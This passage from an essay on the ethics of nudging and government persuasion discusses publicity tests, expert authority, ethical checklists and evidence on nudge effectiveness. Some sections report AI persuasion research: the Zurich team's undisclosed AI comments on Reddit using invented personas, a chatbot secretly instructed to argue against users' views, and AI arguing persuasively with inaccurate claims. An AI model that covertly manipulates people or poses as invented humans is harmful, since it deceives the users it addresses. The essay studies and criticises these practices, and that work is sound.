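Other studies disagree. In *The ethics of self-aware behavioural public policies*, the political scientist Peter John (2023) cites one in which transparency increased people's sense of autonomy and another in which it brought no benefit. He also warns that being invited to reflect may make people think they are in control when someone else has framed the question. Asking people how autonomous they feel cannot reveal this, because a person who has been steered successfully may feel free.

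The experiments show that officials can usually disclose their use of a default and still expect it to work, which removes one excuse for secrecy. Most of the studies tested defaults and had little at stake, so officials cannot assume the same about other techniques or higher-stakes decisions. Disclosing a manipulative influence in small print does not make it respectful, even if the influence still works.

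### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a debate forum on Reddit, told its members that researchers from the University of Zurich had been experimenting on them. People on the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and publicly credit anyone who changes their mind. Over about four months, the researchers had posted more than 1,700 comments written by AI models, using accounts that seemed to belong to ordinary members. Some comments came from invented characters, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some of the comments, a model first guessed the other person's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts, so that the argument could be tailored to that person.

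The researchers were experts in influence, and nobody on the forum had agreed to take part. They told the moderators only after collecting the data. They said that telling members in advance would have spoiled the experiment, that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, and that the research would help protect people from malicious uses of AI. Their draft article reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones. After protests, they decided not to publish it.

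The members had come to the forum to hear arguments, and some of the comments may have contained very good ones, but the members objected to who was making them. A member who gives extra weight to a rape survivor's account of sexual violence is being reasonable, and the researchers used that trust to win an argument with an invented experience.

The experiment fails Kant's test. The forum's rules did not allow undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators said they would have refused if the researchers had asked. The experiment also fails Bovens's more lenient version, because even a watchful reader could not have recognised what was happening. According to the draft, no member voiced a suspicion that the comments were AI-written. Once members were told, they could reconsider their opinions, but it was too late to refuse to take part.

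The researchers' best defence was that some experiments work only if participants don't know everything, as in a drug trial with a placebo. But patients in a drug trial agree not to know which treatment they are getting. The researchers could have asked for volunteers and told them that some comments over the coming months would come from an AI, without saying which. Volunteers might have been more suspicious than ordinary members, which would have made the result less realistic. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had used another method, testing AI arguments on the forum's old posts without showing them to unsuspecting members.

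### When the majority approves

The Zurich researchers would have met resistance because the people they targeted could have stopped them, but a government often targets people who cannot stop it. Suppose the flu agency announces that it will show the exaggerated film only to a religious minority with a low vaccination rate, which makes up 500,000 of the 10 million people on the agency's list. If 80% of everyone else approves and only 10% of the minority does, overall approval is 76.5%. The near-unanimous opposition of the people who would see the film lowers overall approval by only 3.5 percentage points.

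The minister could defend this policy in public and win the next election, so in that sense it passes Thaler and Sunstein's version of the test. Kant anticipated this problem when he said that the powerful do not need to hide their plans.

Bovens asks whether a majority that elects a "nanny-state" government gives it a mandate to nudge people who never wanted to be nudged. He relies on these people to protect themselves by learning to recognise each nudge. This works reasonably well in a cafeteria, where a diner who notices how the food is arranged can reach past the salad. It does less for the religious minority, whose members may know all about the film and still have to live among neighbours and children who have seen and believe it.

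A stricter publicity test would require the agency to defend the influence to its targets with reasons they could accept. It would not need all of them to agree. Tax evaders may dislike reminder letters, but they can hardly deny that their evasion makes other people pay more. The religious minority could accept that flu is dangerous and that an outbreak would hurt their own families, but not that the agency should lie to them about the death rate while telling everyone else the truth.

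Members of the majority could test their approval by asking whether they would still support the film if a government they had voted against showed it to them for a purpose it considered good. Many would not, and they would then need to explain why their neighbours are a fairer target.

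## Who has the authority to shape what the public thinks?

Even when a campaign is honest, useful and open, people may ask what right its makers have to run it. Suppose a supermarket chain wrote to every adult in the country with accurate facts about flu and an appointment already booked at the clinic in its nearest store. Many people would want to know who had asked it to do this, but fewer would if the health service had sent the same letter.

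How much authority someone needs depends on what they are doing. Anyone may publish the balanced summary in version A of the flu campaign, since nobody needs a licence to give accurate information. To send the pre-booked appointments in version B, the agency needs 10 million people's addresses, public money and appointment slots at clinics. It also expects some people to attend because they never get round to cancelling. The right to persuade that Bernays claimed for everyone does not cover version B.

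### Lippmann's experts and Dewey's reply

Lippmann thought that citizens could not know enough to direct a modern government. In *Public Opinion* he argued that people act on the pictures of the world in their heads, and that most of what governments deal with is out of citizens' sight. Voters have little time for public affairs and learn about distant events from short messages written by others. Lippmann did not blame stupidity, since even a brilliant surgeon is an outsider on subjects like oil reserves or railway wages.

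Lippmann's remedy was to give each American government department a permanent staff of researchers who would find the facts for officials and legislators. They would have secure funding, jobs for life and the right to examine any document, so that no politician could control them. Above all, they would investigate and leave the decisions to others, because Lippmann expected experts who did both to become censors, passing on only the facts they thought appropriate.

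One of his wartime stories shows why he worried. In February 1916 German soldiers walked into Fort Douaumont, near Verdun, which the French had left almost empty because orders were confused. French headquarters did not know how the fort had fallen, so its press officers invented a bitter battle with heavy German losses. Military writers concluded that the Germans inside were surrounded and would soon surrender. The press officers had full authority to speak for the army, but they also worked for the generals who had blundered.

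Lippmann wanted the public to judge procedure, for example whether officials had considered the relevant facts and heard the people affected. In his example of a steel dispute, the employer insists that the workers are well paid and the union insists that they are exploited. A neutral chairman sends for the wage tables and finds that one group of workers can live on its pay while two others cannot. The experts have helped outsiders see what the dispute is about without engineering anybody's opinion.

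The American philosopher John Dewey replied in lectures in 1926. He agreed that finding facts is a job for experts, but thought experts who become a separate class lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve. The person wearing a shoe knows best where it pinches, he said, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. Dewey valued elections partly because they force politicians to consult people and argue with them, which reveals what they need.

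The flu agency could easily make the mistake Dewey described. If few people in one district came for the vaccine, its behavioural scientists might assume that residents were frightened and test reassuring letters. At a public meeting, they might learn that the clinic shuts before the evening bus arrives. Comparing letters would not reveal this, because the scientists would already have assumed that the letter was what needed fixing.

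Dewey also argued that nobody can tell how well ordinary people would judge public questions until they get proper information instead of secrecy and propaganda. Lippmann could fairly answer that they still wouldn't have time to read it. But Dewey expected most citizens only to judge what the results of investigations mean for their common concerns, not to carry out the investigations themselves. Citizens can realistically do this for a clinic's opening hours, but it is much less realistic for the terms of a vaccine contract.

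Lippmann and Dewey disagreed mainly about whether experts should inform officials, as Lippmann wanted, or the public, as Dewey wanted. In ordinary times, neither would have let experts choose a policy and then shape public opinion to support it.

### Facts and trade-offs

A virologist can say with authority that a flu vaccine halves hospital admissions, but not that a vaccination programme is worth its cost. Suppose that, in a population of 10 million, 20,000 people would go to hospital with flu if nobody were vaccinated. Vaccinating everyone would prevent 10,000 admissions, and if the programme cost £200 million, that would be £20,000 for each admission prevented. Experts may get these figures wrong, but they are the right people to ask for them.

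Experts have no authority to shape public opinion on whether to spend £200 million on vaccines, on home care for disabled people, or not at all. A health economist can help by converting the benefits into a common unit, such as years of healthy life. Someone must still decide whether a year counts equally for a child and a 90-year-old, and voters can at least remove elected politicians whose answer they reject.

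The same confusion can occur in a single sentence of a letter. "Experts say you should be vaccinated" combines an estimate of the benefit with a judgement that the benefit is worth a sore arm and an afternoon off work. The agency could instead write, "The vaccine halves your risk of going to hospital, and we think most people will find this worth the trouble."

Questions of fact are not entirely separate from questions about trade-offs. Lepenies and Małecka point out that scientists rely on values when deciding whether evidence is strong enough to accept a claim. Researchers who report a side effect on weak evidence will raise more false alarms, while those who wait for strong evidence will leave more patients unwarned. Which error is worse is partly a moral question. This is a good reason to publish the standard of evidence and let outsiders challenge it, although a vote still cannot determine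 whether a vaccine causes fever.

Politicians sometimes have reasons to present political choices as technical ones. *Does public justification face an 'expert problem'?* (Reid, 2024) cites the charge that British ministers did this when they said they were "following the science" on Covid-19. Their choices included who would bear the burden of the restrictions, which epidemiologists could not settle for them.

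### Reasons that citizens cannot check

Reid mainly discusses a problem for a popular theory of legitimacy, which holds that the state may coerce people only if it can justify the law with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. But many laws rest on facts that few citizens can check. For example, hardly any Americans understand the mathematical models behind the Affordable Care Act's rules for health insurance.

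If citizens must be able to check the facts for themselves, this fairly ordinary law and much of modern government are illegitimate. But requiring them to accept whatever experts certify means that people who doubt a model count as unreasonable for not understanding mathematics they never had a realistic chance to learn.

One answer is that reasonable people accept what scientists agree on, because well-functioning scientific institutions are the most reliable source available. Reid thinks this helps little when scientists disagree, as they did about many measures against Covid-19. Forecasts also depended on how people would behave, which is harder to study than a virus. Scientific agreement did rule out President Trump's suggestion that getting sunlight into the body might treat Covid-19, but most people could reject that without a theory of legitimacy.

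Another option is for citizens to judge the experts instead of the evidence. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that someone with a high-school education and an internet connection can assess experts' qualifications, their honesty and how far they agree with one another. This is easier for climate change, on which experts have long broadly agreed, than for a new disease. Judging well also depends on luck, because people who grow up among neighbours who distrust doctors may look for competence and goodwill as carefully as anyone else and still trust the wrong person.

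Reid finds no satisfactory position between uncritically deferring to experts and treating almost any factual claim as reasonable. This problem is less serious for the flu letter, because people can ignore it and scientists have studied flu vaccines for decades.

One objection to engineering public opinion is that it may make experts harder to judge. If most people can judge experts only by signs of honesty, competence and agreement, those signs are their main protection against bad advice. An agency makes the signs less reliable if it chooses a spokesperson because focus groups find her face trustworthy, or hides disagreement on its scientific panel. Even if this leads people to believe something true about flu, it may make them easier to mislead on other subjects.

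### Dignity and domination

In a 2014 review of Sunstein's *Why Nudge?* in The New York Review of Books, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron observed that Sunstein's argument relies heavily on the word "we", meaning the law professors and behavioural economists who understand people's bad choices and have the power to rearrange them. Waldron thought Sunstein said too little about whether the public should trust such people, given that governments sometimes set out to mislead.

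Waldron's deeper objection is about dignity, meaning people's sense of their own worth as choosers. A default that relies on inertia gets employees into a pension but leaves them as inert as before. He would prefer to be made better at choosing.

Waldron finds the problem easier to see when officials select information for its effect. American adults report about 112 million episodes of drink-driving a year, and 10,228 people died in alcohol-related crashes in 2010, roughly one death for every 11,000 episodes. Officials prefer to say that alcohol is responsible for 31% of road deaths. Waldron objects that drivers learn almost nothing from this about how dangerous it is to drive drunk. He is right, but the 31% figure is useful to a voter who wants to compare drink-driving with other causes of road deaths.

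Waldron concedes that openness might reduce the affront, and that automatic enrolment in a pension hardly seems insulting on its own. But he dislikes the prospect of a world in which someone has arranged nearly every choice he makes.

The philosopher Joseph Heath replied, in *Waldron, Sunstein, and nudge paternalism* on In Due Course, that people need to get away from this view. He calls it "Enlightenment 1.0", in contrast to the title of his own book, *Enlightenment 2.0*. Nobody chooses well entirely unaided, and sensible people use shopping lists and alarm clocks, but they set those up for themselves and can throw them away. When a stranger sets up the aid without asking, people can reasonably want to know what entitles the stranger to do so.

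In *The Power to Nudge*, Andreas Schmidt defends the state against a related charge, that it dominates people by nudging them. According to neo-republican philosophers, a person is unfree if someone else has unchecked power over them, even if that power is never used. The usual example is a slave with a kind master. A government with unchecked power to nudge would likewise dominate its citizens, even if every nudge helped them. Schmidt calls this "alien control" and argues that a government can avoid it by nudging openly and under democratic control.

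Schmidt (2018), in *The power to nudge can we democratise choice environments?*, adds that private companies nudge people too, and that public policy can bring some of those nudges under democratic control. This is a strong point because shoppers cannot vote out the manager who puts sweets beside the till. LSE's version of the article opens with a good example of control over a public nudge. In February 2018 the Dutch upper house voted 38 to 36 to register people as organ donors unless they opted out. Elected politicians chose the default in public, and it would have failed if two of them had voted the other way.

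Most nudges get far less scrutiny than this. According to The New Republic, President Obama found nudges useful partly because they did not need the approval of a hostile Congress. Lepenies and Małecka observe that behavioural units tend to work through administrative decisions instead of legislation. Voters can remove a government every few years, but they must judge its whole record at once, and few will change their vote over the wording of a flu letter. Schmidt's defence therefore applies much better to the Dutch register than to a letter that officials approved among themselves.

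### Governments that shape their own voters

Democratic control also works badly if the government controls what voters think. Bernard Williams argued that power should not produce its own acceptance. On this principle, a minister cannot cite an election as authority for shaping opinion if that shaping helped win the election.

Governments may also have an incentive to keep people easy to influence. Schubert (2017), in *Exploring the (behavioural) political economy of nudging*, argues that officials who rely on a bias to nudge people have a reason to preserve it, since they may want to use it again. His argument rests on the assumption that politicians are rational and want to be re-elected, so it does not show that any government has acted on this incentive.

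The danger of a nudge depends on its subject. Booking people flu appointments is unlikely to affect an election. *Ethical Challenges and Frameworks for Behavioural Public Policies* (Ball, Pykett and colleagues, 2021) describes a much worse example from Sunstein and the economist Lucia Reisch, a ballot paper designed to favour whoever already holds office. This is a nudge because voters could still choose anyone, but winning an election cannot give someone the authority to bias the next one.

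A government has less authority to shape public opinion on a subject the more closely that subject bears on its own hold on power. A health ministry has good standing to explain how measles spreads, but very little to run a psychologically tested campaign about how well it handled an outbreak.

### Who is running the campaign?

The table compares five kinds of organisation that might run the flu campaign. The details vary between countries.

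| | Mandate | Power over the public | Who can hold it to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Its ministers belong to an elected government | Laws, taxes and public services | Parliament, courts and voters |
| Independent agency | A law gives it certain tasks | Public money and data, sometimes powers to regulate | Parliament, courts and auditors |
| Scientific academy | Usually its own members, who elect new ones | Its reputation | Other scientists and its funders |
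| Charity | Its founding purpose | Its reputation and donations | Trustees, donors and a regulator |
| Company | Its owners | Advertising, and control over what it sells and how | Owners, customers and regulators |

The ministry has the best mandate but also the most to gain from shaping what voters think. An independent agency has less at stake in an election, so it is a better choice for a long vaccine campaign. It may still want to protect its own budget and reputation, though.

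A scientific academy is well placed to say that the vaccine halves admissions. Its members may also say that the programme is worth the money, but on that question they speak as well-informed citizens, so the academy should not present their view as a finding.

Charities and companies need no public mandate to argue for what they want, because their readers expect them to take a side. This justification fails when they hide who they are. If a vaccine manufacturer secretly funds a patients' group that campaigns for more vaccination, readers will take the group's support as independent evidence. They will make the same mistake about a charity that uses government money to praise a government policy, unless the charity says who is paying.

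Some organisations do not fit into one row. The Behavioural Insights Team began inside the British government and later became partly private. Lepenies and Małecka praise its openness about its experiments, including failed ones, but note that nudge units are much less open about how they choose their subjects. Both would prefer such units to be publicly owned. A government that hires a private firm can at least publish the contract, so that parliament knows what the firm was hired to do.

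### Is majority support enough?

Defenders of nudging often point out that the public likes it. Sunstein and Reisch surveyed six European countries and found that majorities favoured most of the nudges they described, with weaker support in Denmark and Hungary. They found broadly similar results in later surveys elsewhere, although people in Japan were more cautious.

Schubert reviews other studies that make these majorities harder to interpret. People tend to accept nudges they see as open, and prefer those that help them think to those that exploit a bias. In a study in Sweden and the United States, most people accepted the nudges but also said that many of them intruded on freedom of choice. These answers are consistent, since people can think an intrusion worthwhile, but a headline reporting 70% approval would not show that people saw an intrusion.

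David Tannenbaum and colleagues found that people object more to a nudge when they dislike its goal or the politicians behind it. A survey about booked flu appointments may therefore mostly measure what people think of flu vaccines and the current government. To test support for the method itself, the agency could ask some people about booked appointments for vaccination, others about booked appointments to discuss joining the army, and others simply whether officials should book appointments for people without asking them. If approval ranged from 75% to 25% across the three questions, the agency could not claim that the public had endorsed the method.

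Even a reliable survey does not give an agency authority. Respondents have not promised to accept the policy, they cannot withdraw their approval when the agency changes its letter, and nobody has to obey them if they say no. An agency can reasonably use a survey to find out whether it is about to offend people, but it should seek authority from a body that has the power to refuse it.

### Ethical checklists

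In 2019, the behavioural economists Leonhard Lades and Liam Delaney proposed FORGOOD, one of several ethical guides for officials who use behavioural science. The name stands for fairness, openness, respect, goals, opinions, options and delegation. The table applies these criteria to version B, assuming that the letter gives only a time, a place and a phone number for cancelling.

| | What officials should ask | Version B |
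|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Who benefits, and who bears the costs? | Doubtful: some people would lose wages by attending |
| Openness | Can people see the influence and find out why it is there? | Weak, until the letter explains why the agency booked the appointment |
| Respect | Does it respect people's freedom, dignity and privacy? | Yes, if cancelling is easy and the agency handles their data properly |
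| Goals | Is the aim legitimate? | Yes, if the aim is to prevent illness and not to use up spare vaccine |
| Opinions | Do people accept both the aim and the method? | Unknown, until the agency asks about each separately |
| Options | Would something else work better? | Unknown, until the agency tries reminders and evening clinics |
| Delegation | Do these officials have the right and the ability to do this? | Depends on the law that set up the agency |

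The agency could fix most of these problems in a week or two, but fairness may take longer. Suppose booked appointments raise attendance from 52% to 66% among people with regular working hours, but only from 44% to 46% among shift workers. Both groups are better off, but the gap between them grows from 8 percentage points to 20. An agency using FORGOOD would look for this gap, but the framework doesn't include a way to resolve it. Evening appointments might narrow it. If they didn't, the agency would have to decide whether the extra vaccinations were worth the inequality, and experts have no special authority on that trade-off either.

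The agency's standing depends most on what the legislature has delegated to it. A law requiring it to promote vaccination probably allows it to send letters and book appointments. But the legislators who passed that law may never have imagined that the agency would rely on people failing to cancel those appointments. The agency could settle the matter by describing the method to a parliamentary committee and asking for its approval before the first mailing.

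The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, included ethical advice in BASIC, its 2019 handbook on behavioural policy. The handbook advises governments to be transparent, let people opt out, protect their rights, consider who gains and loses, and publish the results. It also advises governments not to hold citizens responsible for consequences they did not consciously choose. Under this advice, the agency in version B could not tell someone who attended out of inertia and had a bad reaction that it had been their own decision. In 2022 the OECD published separate good practice principles on ethics, which, like the handbook, are voluntary.

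As Ball and colleagues summarise it, part of the 2019 advice is that governments should leave behaviour alone unless they can defend changing it as being in the public interest or in line with government priorities. This test is surprisingly weak, because almost any campaign a government wants to run is in line with its own priorities.

Ball and colleagues compared eight such guides, including FORGOOD and BASIC. Most list questions for officials to consider but set out no consequences for ignoring them, and none directly addresses deliberate misuse by the people in charge. The question about options is especially easy to neglect. A consultancy that sells behavioural campaigns has little reason to tell a client that a later bus would do more good.

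The most practical of the eight comes from Fabbri and Faure. They propose an independent body to decide on behavioural policy, and sunset clauses, which end a policy on a fixed date unless someone renews it. For version B, that body could require the agency to publish its answers to the seven FORGOOD questions before sending the letters, and could stop the mailing if the answers were poor. The body would need much the same protections Lippmann wanted for his researchers: secure funds, staff the agency cannot dismiss, and access to the agency's papers, including the letters it tested and rejected.

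## How well does the influence work, and at what cost?

A health agency that shows version C, the exaggerated flu film, needs good results to excuse the falsehood. If the film changes nobody's behaviour, the agency has misled its viewers without any benefit. The justification for version A, the balanced summary, depends less on results, because people are entitled to the facts even if they ignore them.

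In *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, Dung (2025) doubts that weakening a nudge reduces its wrongness as much as its benefit. Dung accepts that a nudge that hardly influences anyone may be less wrong because it poses less of a threat to their autonomy. But a nudge that works ten times as well as another is not obviously ten times as wrong. For example, a doctor who owes a patient the whole truth breaks that duty by slanting the facts, even if the patient's decision stays the same.

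Suppose the agency expected the exaggeration in its film to bring in 20,000 extra people, and it brings in 2,000. The benefit is nine-tenths smaller than expected, but all 10 million viewers have still heard the false death rate. Dung grants that someone who thinks the only wrong is successfully controlling people could say that the harm falls in proportion. That doesn't justify the film, because even viewers who never went to the clinic can complain that the agency lied to them.

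### What nudges achieve

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) gives an influential estimate based on more than 200 studies with over two million participants. After a later correction, the average effect was a Cohen's *d* of 0.43, meaning that the difference between people with and without the nudge was 0.43 times the spread of results within each group. At that size, the average nudged person does more of the desired thing than about two-thirds of people without the nudge. Rearranging the options, for instance by setting a default, worked better than giving information or sending reminders. Results varied so much that Mertens and colleagues expected about 15% of nudges to backfire.

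The true average is probably lower, because researchers and journals prefer to publish successes. Small trials sometimes show large effects by chance, and if the trials with disappointing results go unpublished, the published average will be too high. Mertens and colleagues found signs of this bias and calculated that correcting for a moderate amount of it would lower their figure to about 0.31.

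In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data with a method that combines several models of publication bias. Their average effect was 0.04, or 0.11 when they used only the most precise estimate from each study. Despite the title, the data for nudges as a whole fitted a real average effect and no average effect about equally well, and the most precise estimates favoured a real effect by about three to one. The evidence was much clearer for nudges that give people information. There, the data were 34 times as likely if the average effect was zero as if it was not, which is a reason to doubt that version A would bring many more people to the clinics.

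Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the near-zero average depends on the models' assumption that nudges' true effects are spread evenly on both sides of it. Since 91% of the published estimates are positive, this assumption implies that many harmful nudges went unpublished. But the published record would look much the same if nudges seldom backfired, most did very little and a few did a lot. Looking only at effects in the intended direction, the blog estimates an average of 0.37, with a wide margin of error.

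That figure is too optimistic for an official choosing an untested nudge, who can't know in advance whether it will work. The blog's stronger argument is that the studies have little in common. One found that cafeteria customers ate more when they got bigger portions, which doesn't help an agency decide how to word a vaccine letter. That study's effect size was an enormous 3.08, partly because everyone who cleared their plate got the same score, which made the spread of results look very small.

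Trials run by governments are a better guide. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the results of every trial by two American nudge units, including the failures. They analysed 126 of these trials, which covered 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did the desired thing by 1.4 percentage points. The average was 8.7 points in a comparison group of trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

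In the working-paper version, *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020), the typical group had 484 people in the journal trials and 10,006 in the government ones. A trial with 484 people in each group could reliably detect only effects of about 6 points or more, so the successes it reported tended to look large. The paper also includes people's predictions of the government results. The median guess was 4 points, but people who ran nudges for a living guessed about 2, so an agency planning a campaign should probably ask them what effect to expect.

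The government units mostly changed letters and emails, and the main analysis left out their one trial of defaults, which tend to have larger effects. The average of 1.4 points is therefore a reasonable guess for a reworded flu letter, but probably too low for the pre-booked appointment in version B. Rewording a letter that is going out anyway costs almost nothing, and a 1.4-point increase among 10 million people would mean 140,000 more vaccinations.

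### Nudges compared with taxes

A small effect may still be worth having if the alternatives do no better. *The Value of Behavioral Policies* (List, Rodemeier and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,289 estimates from 610 studies of nudges and prices to calculate the tax or subsidy that would change behaviour as much as the average nudge. For example, the average nudge cuts household electricity use by 4.75%, and a 1% price rise cuts it by about 0.45%, so the nudge has the same effect as a tax of about 11%.

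The table also shows their estimates of the total benefit to society from the nudge and from the best possible tax or subsidy, in dollars per household, drinker, smoker or recipient.

| Market | Average effect of a nudge | Price change with the same effect | Total benefit: nudge | Total benefit: tax or subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 4.75% less use | 11% tax | $104 | $744 |
| Water | 6.5% less use | 17% tax | $23 | $26 |
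| Alcohol | 19% less drinking | 34% tax | $196 | $278 |
| Cigarettes | 14% less demand | 28% tax | $104 | $69 |
| Flu vaccine | 35% more vaccinations | 104% subsidy | $28 | $61 |

In the five markets that List and colleagues studied, nudges changed behaviour more cheaply than taxes or subsidies, but a tax or subsidy did more good overall in every market except cigarettes. Harford (2026), in *Nudge or tax?*, compares nudges to draught excluders, which can save many times what they cost but never warm a house as much as double glazing. To calculate the overall good, List and colleagues assumed that nudges completely correct people's mistakes. When they instead used experimental estimates suggesting that nudges correct only part of those mistakes, taxes did more good for cigarettes too.

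The figure for flu vaccines should be read with the most caution. Taken literally, it means a nudge raises vaccination slightly more than making the vaccine free would, but it rests on only nine estimates of how people respond to price. The 35% is also a relative increase, which would take a vaccination rate of 40% to 54%. The average increase in DellaVigna and Linos's government trials was 8%, which would take the same 40% to about 43%. List and colleagues found signs of publication bias in the vaccine studies, although they report that correcting for it does not change their main results.

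They also count all information as a nudge, including leaflets about the risks of smoking. An accurate leaflet is rational persuasion, so some of the success they credit to nudges is evidence that telling people the truth helps.

### Changing opinions, openly and covertly

Most nudge trials measure what people do rather than what they think, and opinions can be very hard to change outside a laboratory. In 2018 the American political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments and concluded that campaign contact and advertising in general elections probably had no average effect on which candidate people chose.

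Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an AI chatbot, and 3,160 Americans spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version secretly instructed to argue against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The rest had an ordinary version. At the end, some of the ordinary version's users had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their opinion.

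Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which was too small to distinguish from zero. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the effect was tiny but detectable. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points, even though people could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

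The covert chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. The researchers had chosen a subject that touches on jobs and money, and after five weeks they added news stories and suggested topics so that it would come up more often. Even so, 40% of the people assigned to the covert version never saw it mention basic income. When it did, it wrote a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 for the open version.

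This doesn't show that hiding an argument's purpose makes the same argument weaker. Velez and colleagues also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while most of the covert remarks were days or weeks old. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the covert argument in the final 24 hours, they estimate that hearing it had about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. But an influencer who wants to avoid notice has to be brief and wait for an opening, so the effect is weaker partly because of the secrecy.

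A defender of covert methods could fairly object that the researchers paid people to have the open conversation, whereas a health agency can only invite them, and most will decline. But if an agency invited 10 million people to discuss the flu vaccine, just 5% accepted, and the conversation moved them by 21 points, support among all 10 million would rise by about 1 point, as much as the covert chatbot achieved in eight weeks. The people who accepted might be easier or harder to persuade than the participants in the experiment.

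The experiment has other limits. It covered one policy on which few Americans have firm views, and the participants knew they were in a study. A company could also train a chatbot to persuade its users instead of just instructing it to. Velez and colleagues add that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

#### Why open argument can work so well

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with expert human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had each prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved participants' ratings 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The AI models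 moved ratings 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. An AI made to write short messages at human speed only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims also tended to be more persuasive.

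Those claims persuaded people about as well when they were inaccurate as when they were accurate, and people could hardly tell when the other side was making things up. An expert can therefore argue openly, give people only apparent reasons and still mislead them. The study supports arguing in the open, but it also suggests that audiences can't be relied on to catch false claims, so the agency has to check its facts before using them.

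In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while an AI increased it by about 21 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The 21-point effect in the basic income experiment would probably shrink as well. Anyone who wants to change opinion for years will have to repeat the argument or give people a reason they remember.

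#### Does influence have to be covert?

These results suggest that influence need not be covert to work. The open conversation about basic income changed far more minds than the covert remarks did, even though the usual argument for covert influence is that people resist open attempts to change their minds. Earlier experiments also found that defaults usually still work when people are told about them. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on emotion and reasoning, a nudge's effect depends less on whether people know about it than on whether they already wanted the option it favours.

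The University of Zurich's secret AI comments on Reddit don't show that the deception was necessary, because the researchers didn't compare them with similar comments that openly came from an AI.

### What exposure costs

Even if a covert method works slightly better than an open one, it carries the added risk that somebody may expose it. Suppose the flu agency can send its 10 million recipients either of two letters. The open letter gets 1.4% of them, or 140,000 people, to have an injection they would otherwise have missed. The covert letter plays on fears that the agency would not admit to targeting, and gets 1.6%, or 160,000 people, which is 20,000 more.

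If there is a 20% chance that a journalist finds out, and the story would cut vaccination the following winter by 1 percentage point, or 100,000 people, the expected loss is 20% of 100,000. That is 20,000 people, which cancels the whole gain. If trust took three winters to recover, a chance of exposure of about 7% would be enough to cancel it. These estimates leave out any loss of trust that spreads to other vaccines.

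The chance of exposure at which the covert letter stops being worthwhile is the extra uptake it produces divided by the uptake the agency would lose if exposed. Here that is 0.2 points divided by 1 point, or 20%, whatever the size of the mailing. A much more effective covert letter, one that got 3.4% of people to the clinic, would be worthwhile even if exposure were certain, because its gain of 200,000 would outweigh the loss of 100,000. The agency would then have to face the moral objection directly, because it could no longer reject the letter for reducing uptake.

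The agency would struggle to find out whether the gain was real. If about half the recipients would have the injection anyway, it would need a trial with roughly a million people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 0.2 percentage points. With the same effort, it could test several open letters, and one of those might close the gap.

The damage from exposure is also hard to predict. In the basic income experiment, people who used the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to think it was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it, although their trust in it did not measurably fall. Nobody had told them about the secret instructions, so the experiment did not test how they would react if the instructions were exposed.

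A real scandal can do far more harm. In 2011 Pakistanis learned that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden, and the Taliban used the news to discredit vaccines. The economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann found that vaccination rates fell, especially in districts with strong support for Islamist parties. The CIA was spying, not trying to change opinions, so a manipulative flu letter would probably do much less harm. But the case shows that people who learn of a deception may turn against the vaccine as well as the deceivers.

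### Do nudges crowd out stronger policies?

A campaign can also do harm by making people think a problem needs no other solution. In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein reported six experiments on support for a carbon tax. People supported the tax less if there was also a plan to enrol households in green electricity by default. The plan seems to have given them false hope of solving the problem without much cost. The researchers could remove the effect by explaining how little the default would achieve and making the tax look less costly.

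Nick Chater and Loewenstein had both long favoured interventions aimed at individuals, but they later argued that their own field had drawn attention away from the systems people live in. Behavioural scientists, they said, had taught governments to look for the causes of obesity, pollution and poor pensions in individual weakness. Companies that oppose regulation have promoted this focus on individuals. The oil company BP, for example, popularised the idea of a personal carbon footprint, which encourages people to examine their own habits before they examine the oil industry.

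This charge is especially relevant to campaigns that aim to change opinions. A default can enrol a household in green electricity without conveying any message about who should solve climate change, but a campaign that tells people to watch their own emissions may change their beliefs about who is responsible. If they then oppose a carbon tax because they think climate change is a matter of personal responsibility, the campaign has had a spillover effect that its planners may never measure.

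Sunstein replies that there is no reliable evidence that nudges crowd out stronger measures, and that he has never seen it happen in North America or Europe. From 2009 to 2012 he ran the White House office that reviews regulations, and he points out that the Obama administration issued more than 2,000 regulations in that time, most of which had nothing to do with nudging.

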